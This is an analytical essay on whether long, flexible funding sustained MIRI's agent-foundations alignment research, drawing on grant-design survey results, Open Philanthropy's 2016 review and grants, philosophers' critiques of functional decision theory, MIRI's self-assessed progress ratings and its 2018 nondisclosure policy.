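A funder can't easily give tenure, but it can offer a longer grant. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked 4,175 American professors how they would use an imaginary grant. Each grant had a random amount, from $100,000 to $2 million, and a random length, from two to ten years. The professors chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make from a list that included taking on riskier projects, working faster and moving in new directions.

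On average, longer grants made no clear difference to whether professors chose riskier projects, but they did make a difference among those with tenure. The effect of making a grant about 2.7 times as long on the chance of choosing riskier work was roughly ten percentage points greater for tenured professors than for the rest. Longer grants also made professors in general less interested in speed. Larger grants pushed them towards expanding existing projects, and smaller ones towards new directions.

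Because the length was assigned at random, its effect on the answers is causal, though the answers only describe what people intend to do. Tenure was not assigned at random, and tenured professors also tend to have more reputation and resources to risk, so job security may not be the only reason for the difference. Only about 3% of the people invited completed the survey, although they resembled the rest on the measures Myers and Tham could check.

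Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors may ignore the length of a grant because their next evaluation will come too soon for it to matter. This makes it hard to predict how researchers at a theory institute would respond. They have no tenure, so a long grant to their employer might not make them bolder unless the employer also promised to keep them. But they are not preparing for a tenure committee, so they may feel free to use the extra time as tenured professors would.

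The effects were small. Making a grant 15–30% longer or larger, a realistic change for a funder, shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design probably matters more for who applies than for how the winners work.

They asked researchers how much money each would give up for a longer grant. For grants averaging about $780,000, an extra year was worth roughly $57,000, or 7% of the total. Researchers who needed little equipment, had trouble raising money elsewhere, or disliked risk would give up more. Long, modest grants should therefore appeal to theorists with unusual agendas, who have low expenses and few funders, but also to cautious people who mainly want a steady job.

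## Did secure funding keep these agendas going?

The case for crediting secure funding with the survival of unusual alignment research has four premises:

1. Ordinary funders would not have paid for the work.
2. A few funders paid anyway, on long and loose terms.
3. Without that money, the researchers would have stopped or changed subject.
4. The length and freedom of the funding mattered, and not only the amount.

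The argument holds only if all four are true. If the researchers would have carried on without secure funding, it made very little difference. If only the amount mattered, short grants adding up to the same sum would have worked as well. Most of the evidence comes from MIRI.

### Who else might have paid

Open Philanthropy predicted in 2016 that MIRI would probably get little money from traditional sources. It was not reporting repeated rejections, but the prediction was reasonable because public science agencies rely on referees from established subfields, and much of MIRI's work did not belong to any of them.

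Some parts of the agenda are close to established academic fields, and funders can support those parts through a university. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 for 2021–2025 to set up a laboratory under Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University, which works on the decision theory and game theory that advanced AI agents would need to cooperate. Game theory has journals, conferences and many referees, so a theorist working on a similar problem has options that someone working on self-trust does not. A department might have hired a few of MIRI's researchers on that basis, though they would probably have drifted towards questions their new colleagues cared about.

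More money for this kind of theory has also become available since MIRI took it up. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a total of $1.44 million for Eisenstat, Payor, Kosoy's group, AFFINE and John Wentworth, slightly more than Open Philanthropy promised MIRI per year in its 2017 grant. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the British AI Security Institute's alignment team have founded Sequent, a nonprofit that will back several under-resourced lines of research.

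So the first premise is fairly strong for 2013 to 2016 and weaker for the years since. But even now, most of the alternative funders are other patrons who already worry about AI catastrophe. For example, all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations were for grants of Jaan Tallinn's money.

### Why Open Philanthropy funded work it doubted

Despite its doubts, Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant to MIRI mainly because it was unsure of its own judgement, since so few people were clearly qualified to assess MIRI's work. Among its technical advisers, Paul Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. He may have seen something the others missed, but he had also collaborated with MIRI, so his optimism is not entirely independent evidence.

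Uncertainty alone would justify funding almost anything, so a funder also needs a reason to think that wrongly turning down a project would have serious consequences. Open Philanthropy's reason was that if MIRI's work was better than it looked, few other funders were likely to correct that mistake.

Open Philanthropy also valued different approaches in the field. It thought that MIRI was unusually pessimistic about how hard it would be to make AI systems safe, and that it was useful for some people to focus on how the standard methods could fail. It expected the money to add researchers to the field without drawing many away from more useful work.

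Part of the grant was for past work. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the value alignment problem early and in detail. The grant also compensated MIRI's senior staff for the considerable time they spent on the review.

None of these reasons required MIRI to prove an important theorem in the coming year, and they did little to settle how much to give. Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose an amount that would accurately signal its attitude.

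The funder said it expected to stop renewing the grant within two to three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. That case could rest on a more easily evaluated argument for the theory's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda, or some other kind of benefit.

Within about a year, Open Philanthropy had at least part of a stronger case for funding MIRI. A highly regarded machine-learning researcher had reviewed "Logical Induction" very favourably, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now had more confidence that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. It offered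 MIRI three years of general support.

This grant fits the second premise well, because a sceptical funder paid for a long time on loose terms. But it was partly a reward for a result. If the researchers had proved nothing that impressed an outsider in 2016, MIRI might well have received another one-year grant instead.

### A donor who was not convinced either

MIRI did not depend only on Open Philanthropy at the time. According to MIRI, 251 donors gave $589,248 in its 2016 fundraiser, more than that year's Open Philanthropy grant.

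One person who gave to MIRI for the first time that winter explained why. The donor was not convinced that MIRI's agenda, or any other, would solve alignment, and wanted the field to keep several going. Safety research based on machine learning was growing quickly and lacked people more than money. MIRI had candidates to hire and had just missed its fundraising target, so a donation there was more likely to produce additional research.

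The donor had also misjudged MIRI before. Its researchers repeatedly failed to explain why decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later. That made it more plausible that they were right about other things they could not yet explain. This is fairly weak support for any particular theorem, but a sensible reason not to demand a clear explanation every year.

One donor preferred to fund MIRI and tell it about their objections, because they thought withholding money to make MIRI change direction would be uncooperative.

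### Averaging the votes

From 2019, Open Philanthropy set the size of its grants to MIRI through a small committee of its staff and outside advisers. The members read material from several organisations, met to discuss them, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some for later. The final grants were the averages of these votes, according to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*.

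Averaging the amounts that committee members would give can favour an organisation with a few strong supporters. Suppose three of five members would give an organisation nothing, one would give it $3 million, and one would give it $7 million. The organisation would get $2 million, whereas a majority vote on whether to fund it would have given it nothing. Open Philanthropy chose averages over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement.

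In the first round, the committee's method led to a two-year grant of $2,112,500, according to MIRI (2019). Open Philanthropy added $540,000 that November. When it announced the addition, it gave no new argument for the research and described the pros and cons as basically unchanged. It wrote much the same about the $7.7 million grant of 2020. These short notices do not contain the stronger case that Open Philanthropy had asked for in 2016, though the committee's members may have had better reasons than the notices give.

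Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had struggled to understand these organisations well enough to provide the oversight that its share of their funding called for. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. A donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did was adding money without an independent judgment of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its grantmaking teams.

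### Would the researchers have stopped?

Several members of MIRI's agent-foundations team continued their research after losing their salaries in 2024, which suggests that the salaries weren't the only thing keeping them on the subject.

But looking for money took time away from research, as Demski found. AFFINE's joint application won only small sums, and the former colleagues then seemed likely to apply for funding separately, according to a comment under MIRI (2024), the newsletter that announced the closure. MIRI had raised money for all of them at once. If five researchers each spend two months a year on applications, together they lose ten months of research, nearly a year of one person's work.

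At least one of MIRI's theorists left alignment research. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of "Logical Induction", now works on enhancing human intelligence, according to his Manifund profile. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports that after seven years at MIRI he concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the alignment problem. Because he left over the problem's difficulty, his case doesn't support the third premise, but it does show that a paid position was not always enough to keep someone.

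The closure is also an imperfect test of what would have happened without the funding. By 2024 the researchers had published results, made reputations and met people who might pay them, while a newcomer in 2013 had few of these advantages. Someone who can continue after eleven years of institutional support might never have started without it. "Logical Induction" also needed five authors who could spend long periods on the same problem. The third premise looks weak for the people already in the field in 2024, but much more plausible for the group that MIRI built up before then.

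### The same money in ten parts

In 2016 a member of MIRI's board argued that secure funding is especially valuable in a field without agreed standards, because outsiders' judgements there are unreliable and researchers who have to satisfy them may avoid an approach that would have worked. The board member conceded that researchers with secure funding might typically waste more time, but expected the few who succeed to do better work, and thought that most of the value would come from that work.

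The security of funding can affect whether an agenda survives, even when the amount on offer is the same. Suppose a patron has $5 million for a theory group. The patron could promise all of it over ten years, or offer $500,000 a year for up to ten years and renew the grant only if the group has produced a result that an outsider can recognise. If the group has a 70% chance of such a result in any year, then with yearly renewal it has only about a 4% chance (0.7⁹) of the nine successes in a row it needs to receive the full amount. On average it would receive about $1.6 million.

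| Terms | Chance of funding for all ten years |
|---|---|
| One ten-year grant | 100% |
| Annual grants, a result needed every year | 4% |
| The same, but the group works on two such problems and either result will do | 43% |
| Annual grants that end only after two years in a row without a result | 54% |

The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that each year's luck is independent of the last. Still, a funder who forgives one bad year can help the group a great deal without promising money beyond the next year. An institute can also protect its researchers by working on several problems, because one person's results can keep the institute funded through another's bad year.

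Faced with a 4% chance, the group would look for problems that gave it something to show every December. It might then survive as an organisation while giving up its original agenda.

MIRI's history suggests that funders' patience with slow results mattered more than how long they promised to give. Its best-known theorem came before the three-year grant and helped to win it. Until then, MIRI relied on donors who had promised nothing but kept giving even in years without a major result.

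The long grants may have mattered more after 2017, when MIRI had a larger staff to pay, although by then it was putting much of its effort into newer research.

MIRI seeks flexibility from its donors. In the discussion under its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025), an employee wrote that the institute wants to try many odd projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one exhaustively. The employee added that donors who want a specific product should give MIRI less money. Donors who give on those terms are trusting the leaders' judgement.

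A later dispute was also possible only because general-support grants leave open how the money will be used. *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective on the alignment field, defends agent foundations as the one part of the field that still consistently aims at deep scientific progress. In the comments, Wei Dai, who did early work on decision theory, objected that a larger grant from Open Philanthropy to MIRI in 2016 would have paid for a small team to try to build a self-improving AI. The retrospective's author asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, and argued that the plan's first step was to solve agent foundations anyway. Dai cited a plan from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and what a former employee had said.

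### Would enthusiasts have done the work anyway?

Patrons may have been paying for work that people would have done unpaid, and some of the early work looks like this. One commenter on the retrospective contributed the main result to a paper on Löbian cooperation. In this setup, two programs play a game where each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Each can read the other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A theorem in logic due to Martin Löb implies that both find the proof and cooperate.

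This contributor now thinks agent foundations has little connection to aligning the AI systems that companies are building, and describes it as "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". The contributor thinks others should decide whether it deserves money. Someone with that attitude doesn't need funding to start working on it.

Interest in the work is not always enough to keep people going without a full-time salary, though. In the same comments, a former research associate of the institute recalls joining in the hope of doing mathematics on decision theory while working at Google. There was less of that mathematics than expected, and the many emails about saving the world were overwhelming on top of a job. The associate left the programme later that year. A full-time salary would have left time to read the emails, but it might not have made them more interesting.

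Enthusiasm can explain some of the ideas and why people kept working on them in 2024. It explains less well how several researchers could work together full time for years. People who enjoyed the subject enough to work on it unpaid are also more likely to be commenting on it a decade later than people who needed a salary and went elsewhere.

### Did the leaders matter more than the money?

A different explanation is that agent foundations lasted at MIRI for as long as its leaders believed in it. The institute has changed course often. By its own account, its founders first assumed that an AI smarter than humans would also be more moral. Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in reasoning well and reducing the risk of human extinction. MIRI says it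 began to focus on agent foundations in 2013.

Agent foundations did better at MIRI when money was short than when it was plentiful, so funding doesn't seem to have decided the agenda's fortunes. It was MIRI's main agenda in the lean years up to 2016, but had to share the institute with newer work after the record fundraising of 2017. It lost its team in 2024, when MIRI had enough money to skip its planned fundraiser.

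A MIRI employee gave much the same explanation in the discussion of the closure, saying that the leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee still thought it was good that the research existed. One supporter of the team drafted an open letter against the closure, but had a change of mind after talking to the researchers. The supporter decided they would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their agenda, than in one that had little hope for their work.

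Past success did not keep the agent-foundations team going either. The employee who answered donors in 2025, speaking personally and not for MIRI, called agent foundations a "slam dunk at the time". The employee said MIRI usually sets its budget by asking whether a project is worth doing, and then how to find the money, and that projects had little chance without someone who had a clear and ambitious vision for them. By 2024 the two people who had sponsored the team no longer had that kind of hope for it.

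The leaders' convictions explain the end of the programme better than money does, but the programme still needed money for salaries, as the hiring limits of 2016 showed. Donors had also left the leaders free to decide, which is why the leaders' opinions mattered so much in 2024.

The safest claim is therefore that from 2013 to 2024, donors who did not insist on quick proof of usefulness let a small group at MIRI work on agent foundations full time, when few others would have paid for it. The group probably did more than its members would have done unpaid or on separate grants. Equally patient donors who gave a year at a time might have achieved the same.

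## What feedback theoretical alignment work can get

Donors who wait years for results still need some way to tell whether the work is going well, and so do the researchers. Checking a proof is much easier than finding out whether the theorem will ever matter for AI safety, as logical induction showed.

### Kinds of feedback

| Source | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | A false theorem or a gap in the argument | That a true theorem is about the wrong problem |
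| Peer review | Weak arguments, unclear writing, neglect of earlier work | Value outside the questions a field usually asks |
| Expert judgement of relevance | A problem that real AI systems are unlikely to have | Merits that take months to explain |
| Experiment | A method that fails when someone builds it | Problems that arise only in systems nobody has built yet |
| Use by other researchers | A result that helps nobody else | Uses that come decades later |
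| Funders' decisions | A loss of confidence among informed people | Which part of the work is at fault |
| Forecasts of one's own progress | Overconfidence and stalled problems | Whether the problems matter |

Funders' decisions are especially hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI reflected doubts about the research, gratitude for past work and several other considerations, so a MIRI researcher could not learn from the amount alone what to do differently. They could learn far more from the review behind the grant.

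### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. All five were in "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that deals with sound reasoning and decision-making. Four concerned logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that take too long to check. The fifth was about computer systems that reason about systems like themselves.

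Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside academics (seven computer science professors and a graduate student). Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. The advisers and decision-makers then discussed their impressions at a day-long meeting.

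The outside academics never saw the fifth result, logical induction. MIRI had not yet written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation. The selection of results also favoured work by newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an extra hire might contribute and had asked for this emphasis.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would do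 substantially better.

The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That outcome looks much more likely now than it did in 2016.

### An impressive paper of doubtful relevance

One paper did impress its outside reviewer. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar studied a program that may replace itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version must check its own successor in the same way. It would therefore help if the program could trust any proof in its own logic, but Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a consistent logic of the usual kind can't prove even its own consistency.

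Fallenstein and Kumar got around this by having each program assume more than its successor. A program that must allow for ten successive replacements assumes that ten nested "inaccessible cardinals" exist, infinities so large that standard set theory can't prove there are any. Its successor assumes nine, and so on. They proved that if a statement can be proved inside the program's model of its own logic by assuming *n* of these infinities, the statement is true as long as *n* + 1 exist. They also wrote software that proves results of this kind automatically.

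In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of one paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. The paper had also appeared at an academic conference on theorem proving.

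The same adviser rated the paper less promising than usual as safety research. The adviser expected powerful AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped, so they would probably never face this problem, and there were probably easier solutions if they did. A second adviser thought the paper about as promising as other safety proposals, but also doubted that practical systems would face the problem. Overall, the paper did well on technical quality and poorly on relevance.

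In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) replied that MIRI used logic because it was the best tool available for describing claims about what a program will do, not because MIRI expected advanced AI to work by proving theorems. He also argued that if rules of thumb approximate a method that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either. This dispute is about what future AI systems will be like and how well their designers will need to understand them, so rereading the proof can't settle it.

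An experiment could settle the narrower question of whether the method works in practice. The outside reviewer noted that nobody had yet tried it on actual self-updating software and suggested a case study. Kumar was already leading a follow-on project, but Soares reported slow progress because the theorem-proving software needed work. The project exposed practical obstacles that proving the theorem had not.

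### Errors and disagreements

Another of the papers, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", was about predicting the results of computations when the answers take longer and longer to arrive. One outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of a key step and could not confirm the main theorem, but suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. Finding and fixing the gaps did not require the reviewer and MIRI to agree about AI.

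The two outside reviewers of this paper disagreed on more basic matters, and their reviews show that even specialists can be unreliable judges of how hard or original a result is. One thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. One listed earlier research that allowed for unbounded delays, while the other knew of none. The first also asked why the paper had ignored a standard forecasting method, and Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail.

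A third paper, "Inductive Coherence", gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relations between them. One reviewer thought its theorems were probably correct but not very interesting. The algorithm was extremely slow, and a user who stopped it early probably couldn't tell how far its answer was from the final one. Soares replied that earlier ideal methods could not be computed at all, so a slow one was progress. An adviser raised a more direct safety concern, that the theorem guaranteed good reasoning eventually but a real system has to act after a limited time.

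Soares accepted that neither paper was especially compelling alone, but he was more interested in the conflict between their methods. One adviser also noticed the conflict and thought it might lead to something more exciting. MIRI had already resolved it in the confidential result on logical induction.

### The predicted lack of enthusiasm

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict how they would turn out. He gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers' verdicts.

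| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer was much impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two critical reviews |
| Kosoy's draft on optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | A very favourable review |

Soares correctly predicted that most of the papers would get a cool reception, but he gave the one that did best only a 10% chance of a good verdict. He also wrote that serious technical flaws would surprise him. He thought outsiders would have preferred a paper that Open Philanthropy did not include in the review, on how game-playing agents can learn to predict each other, and he gave it at least a 40% chance of a good verdict.

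MIRI also predicted that even if it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If so, their lack of enthusiasm was weak evidence against the research.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a group has made real progress. Reviewers praise the work of 20% of groups that have made progress and 10% of groups that haven't. A review without praise then lowers the funder's estimate only to 47%, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) = 0.47. Praise raises it to 67%, because praise is twice as likely if the group has made progress.

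But a group with nothing to show could make the same prediction. A critic of MIRI argued at the time that it had received an unusually fair hearing, since two of the people judging it had worked with it before and one had studied the agenda for 100 hours, and that if even they could not see the value, the simplest explanation was that there wasn't much. That argument is fairly strong against the papers under review but weaker against the whole agenda, because the reviewers who knew least about MIRI had not seen its best result.

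### One favourable review

The verdict changed within about a year, after the favourable review of logical induction that helped MIRI win its much larger three-year grant. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated them highly. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research and said it would not generally make a comparable grant to a laboratory based on one such review.

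The 2016 reviews may still have been right, because the academics judged preliminary papers, while the new reviewer judged the result those papers had led to. The new reviewer's praise helped Open Philanthropy judge the technical quality of MIRI's work, which had been one of its earlier difficulties, but it was much weaker evidence that advanced AI systems would need that work.

Open Philanthropy had not found an admirer of similar standing before. But a funder that keeps looking will eventually find someone enthusiastic about almost anything. With the invented numbers above and ten reviewers who judge independently, the chance of at least one favourable review is 89% for a group that has made progress and 65% for one that hasn't. If the funder knows only that somebody liked the work, its estimate of the chance that the group has made progress should rise from 50% to 58%, compared with 67%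 after praise from a single reviewer chosen in advance.

Still, one excellent judge's opinion can matter more than the average opinion to a funder seeking a small chance of a very large benefit, as Open Philanthropy was. But MIRI might well have received less money for the same theorem if a different researcher had read the paper, or if the same one had been too busy.

### Dewey's estimate

Dewey published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He gave a mature version of the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because other research might make the theory unnecessary. He had more hope for training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

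He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system, and such a case was most likely to raise his estimate. This gave MIRI a reasonably clear test that did not require waiting for advanced AI. Soares expected the theory to help more generally, much as probability theory helps people understand and design machine-learning methods.

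Dewey also took it as a bad sign that few AI researchers supported the approach, although he knew such evidence could mislead. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory, mostly because a few philosophers who had studied the work closely told him so, yet few other philosophers had taken it up. He attributed this to poor communication and social barriers. But he thought these explained less of the lack of interest among AI researchers, because those researchers had taken up other topics MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility.

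Dewey's 10% estimate was partly based on trust. He respected MIRI's researchers and raised it because they were so much more optimistic than he was, so to that extent it was not independent feedback on their judgement. He still wanted funders to support some of this work so they could find out whether it was more important than it looked, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

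Even after 100 hours, the two sides did not fully understand each other. Partway through, Dewey wrote down what he had learned, and Soares found many misunderstandings in it, for which he later blamed himself. An academic who spends a few days on a paper is unlikely to judge its relevance any better. The dispute was still open five years later, when Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022) called the approach one of the most controversial in AI safety.

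### Philosophers on MIRI's decision theory

MIRI's decision theory is a good test of ordinary peer review, because philosophy journals regularly publish on the subject. Suppose a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Under causal decision theory, the most popular view, the person should take both, because the choice can't change what is already inside. Under MIRI's functional decision theory, the person should consider what would follow if their method of deciding gave a different answer. Since the prediction depends on that method, they should take only the second box.

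Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on functional decision theory and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He calls some of the theory's recommendations "insane", but says this was not why he thought the paper unready, since the arguments in published papers rarely convince him either. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, neglected earlier work and did not properly support its main claims. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of revision.

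Some of his complaints were easy to act on, such as the paper's failure to mention two similar theories that other philosophers had already published. Another was much harder to address. A method of deciding is a mathematical function, so its output for a given input is fixed. Supposing that it gave a different output is like supposing that 7 is even, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The theory therefore needs an account of how to reason sensibly about impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares had already called this their main open question, so the referee had confirmed a gap they knew about.

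The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the theory's advice in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his main example, someone must choose between a free box on the left and an empty box on the right that costs $100. A predictor who is almost never wrong put a bomb in the left box if she expected the person to take the right box, and she left a note saying that the bomb is there. Functional decision theory tells the person to take the left box anyway and burn to death. A defender can answer that people who follow this rule almost never find a bomb, and so save $100. MacAskill thinks that is irrelevant to someone who can see the bomb.

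The two sides of this debate in decision theory disagree about whether to judge a choice by its results in the situation at hand or by how people who choose that way tend to fare. Neither has made a mistake that the other could point out in a proof. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as being at an impasse but proposes a way out.

A different paper on the theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), did pass peer review. It presented the theory along with new counterexamples to its rivals. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced that *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected journals in the subject, had accepted the paper. So MIRI's ideas could meet ordinary academic standards, at least when a professional philosopher and a MIRI researcher worked together. But the referees were judging a contribution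 to philosophy, and their approval is very little evidence about whether the theory will help anyone build a safe AI system.

### MIRI's marks for itself

MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) named progress on its open research problems as the institute's top goal for that year. Soares forecast how much progress MIRI would make in each area, and MIRI later rated what it had achieved, both on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). The table shows the forecast followed by the rating for each of MIRI's five original categories, which MIRI gave alongside its newer ones.

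| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (how an agent learns about a world it is part of) | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Error tolerance (keeping design mistakes from causing disaster) | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Value specification (giving an AI system the right goals) | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

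Eight of the 15 forecasts were exactly right. The errors add up to 14 points, an average of 0.93. Forecasting a 3 every time would have done slightly worse, with an average error of 1.13. For 2016 and 2017, repeating the previous year's rating would have given an average error of 0.7, compared with 1.0 for Soares's forecasts. Ten forecasts are too few to show that repeating the rating is a better method, and it would have missed the sharp drop in the rating for logical uncertainty in 2017, which Soares predicted exactly.

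The largest forecasting misses were in Vingean reflection, where logical induction proved unexpectedly useful. Progress on error tolerance was disappointing in 2016, partly because the research was still at an early stage. MIRI also said its researchers had spent a lot of time that year writing up results and proposals, which Soares considered one of MIRI's main mistakes. Getting better feedback from outsiders therefore took time away from research, because outsiders could not review work that nobody had written up.

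In 2018 MIRI merged most of the last three areas into one. Its 2016 forecasts for the three had been three points too low, two points too high and one point too high. In the merged category, the forecast was 3 and the rating was 4, so a single one-point miss replaced three misses. Under the new categories, six of nine forecasts were exactly right and the average error fell to 0.67. MIRI warned readers that the change made its forecasts look better than they had been.

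These ratings are weak evidence of progress because the people who chose the problems and forecast the results also helped to grade them. The grades depended mainly on how important they thought the year's biggest results were, and included work that MIRI had not yet written up, so outsiders could not check them. MIRI gave itself the top mark for logical uncertainty in both 2015 and 2016, while Open Philanthropy's reviewers were unimpressed by most of its papers on that subject. Even a perfect forecasting record would show only that Soares knew how fast the research was going, not that it was going in the right direction.

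The low marks are more informative, since MIRI had little reason to understate its progress. Over the three years it gave itself an average of 4 for logical uncertainty, but 1.3 each for error tolerance and value specification. Open Philanthropy's advisers had consistently found those two topics more promising than highly reliable agent design. A donor who shared the advisers' view could see from MIRI's own figures that it was making the least progress on the topics where they thought progress would help most.

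## Did security shield the work from useful feedback?

MIRI's critics can argue that secure funding made it easy for the institute to avoid or ignore outsiders, so less criticism reached its researchers or changed what they did. The argument also assumes that the missing criticism was right and would have led to better decisions while they still mattered. It fails if any of these steps is false. If the outsiders were wrong, MIRI lost little by not hearing them. If its leaders would have ignored outsiders on any income, secure funding was not the cause.

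The best evidence for the argument is a policy that MIRI announced in November 2018.

### Nondisclosed-by-default

Under this policy, MIRI kept most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI gave several reasons for the policy in its announcement.

MIRI was wary of publishing partly because it feared helping people build dangerous AI. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers off, and the errors can add up. Interval arithmetic tracks a lower and an upper bound instead, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes no calculation faster, so a safety insight similar to interval arithmetic would be harmless to publish. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, and a safety insight similar to that might speed up AI development. MIRI couldn't tell in advance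 which kind it would find, and it thought long delays before publishing might be necessary.

The same fear seemed to affect the research. Several researchers, including Soares, noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported that they could think more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew the conversation would stay private.

MIRI also wanted to save time. Soares thought its current work was at best like Michael Faraday's notes on electricity and magnetism, which filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood the reasons for the research, so he doubted that they were getting much out of it.

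These reasons would apply to a poor institute as much as a rich one. They are also hard for outsiders to assess. Only someone who had read the unpublished work could judge how dangerous it was, and people may feel more creative when nobody will challenge them, even if their ideas are no better.

MIRI said openly that it expected more difficulty recruiting and assessing researchers, helping people elsewhere, and raising money from donors who could not see the work. It also expected less useful feedback from visitors and outside researchers. It planned to offset some of the harm to recruitment and was not very worried about slowing other people down, but it expected to feel the other drawbacks in full. So it knowingly gave up outside feedback because it judged that the gain in speed was worth more.

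### What the money did

MIRI wrote that these drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier. But outreach no longer seemed to be its main strength, and funding was less of a bottleneck than before, though still something of one. About a year after its best fundraising year yet and Open Philanthropy's three-year grant, MIRI concluded that the approach "now seems workable". In the same post, it told potential recruits that they could pursue research without having to write grant proposals.

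Money therefore made the policy possible but was not the motive for it. Secrecy was still a financial risk, because at the end of 2018 MIRI's reserves and promised grants did not cover its next two years of spending. MIRI kept the policy even after a disappointing 2019 fundraiser, when several donors complained about the secrecy, so its leaders' convictions probably mattered more than their financial security. The large cryptocurrency gifts that made donors' complaints almost irrelevant came more than two years after MIRI announced the policy.

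Secure funding removed some occasions for scrutiny. An institute that asks the public for money has to explain what it did with the last round. In December 2020, MIRI skipped its winter fundraiser and said it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid. MIRI (2024), an update for donors, says the institute had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 because it received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had reduced its ambitions in alignment research.

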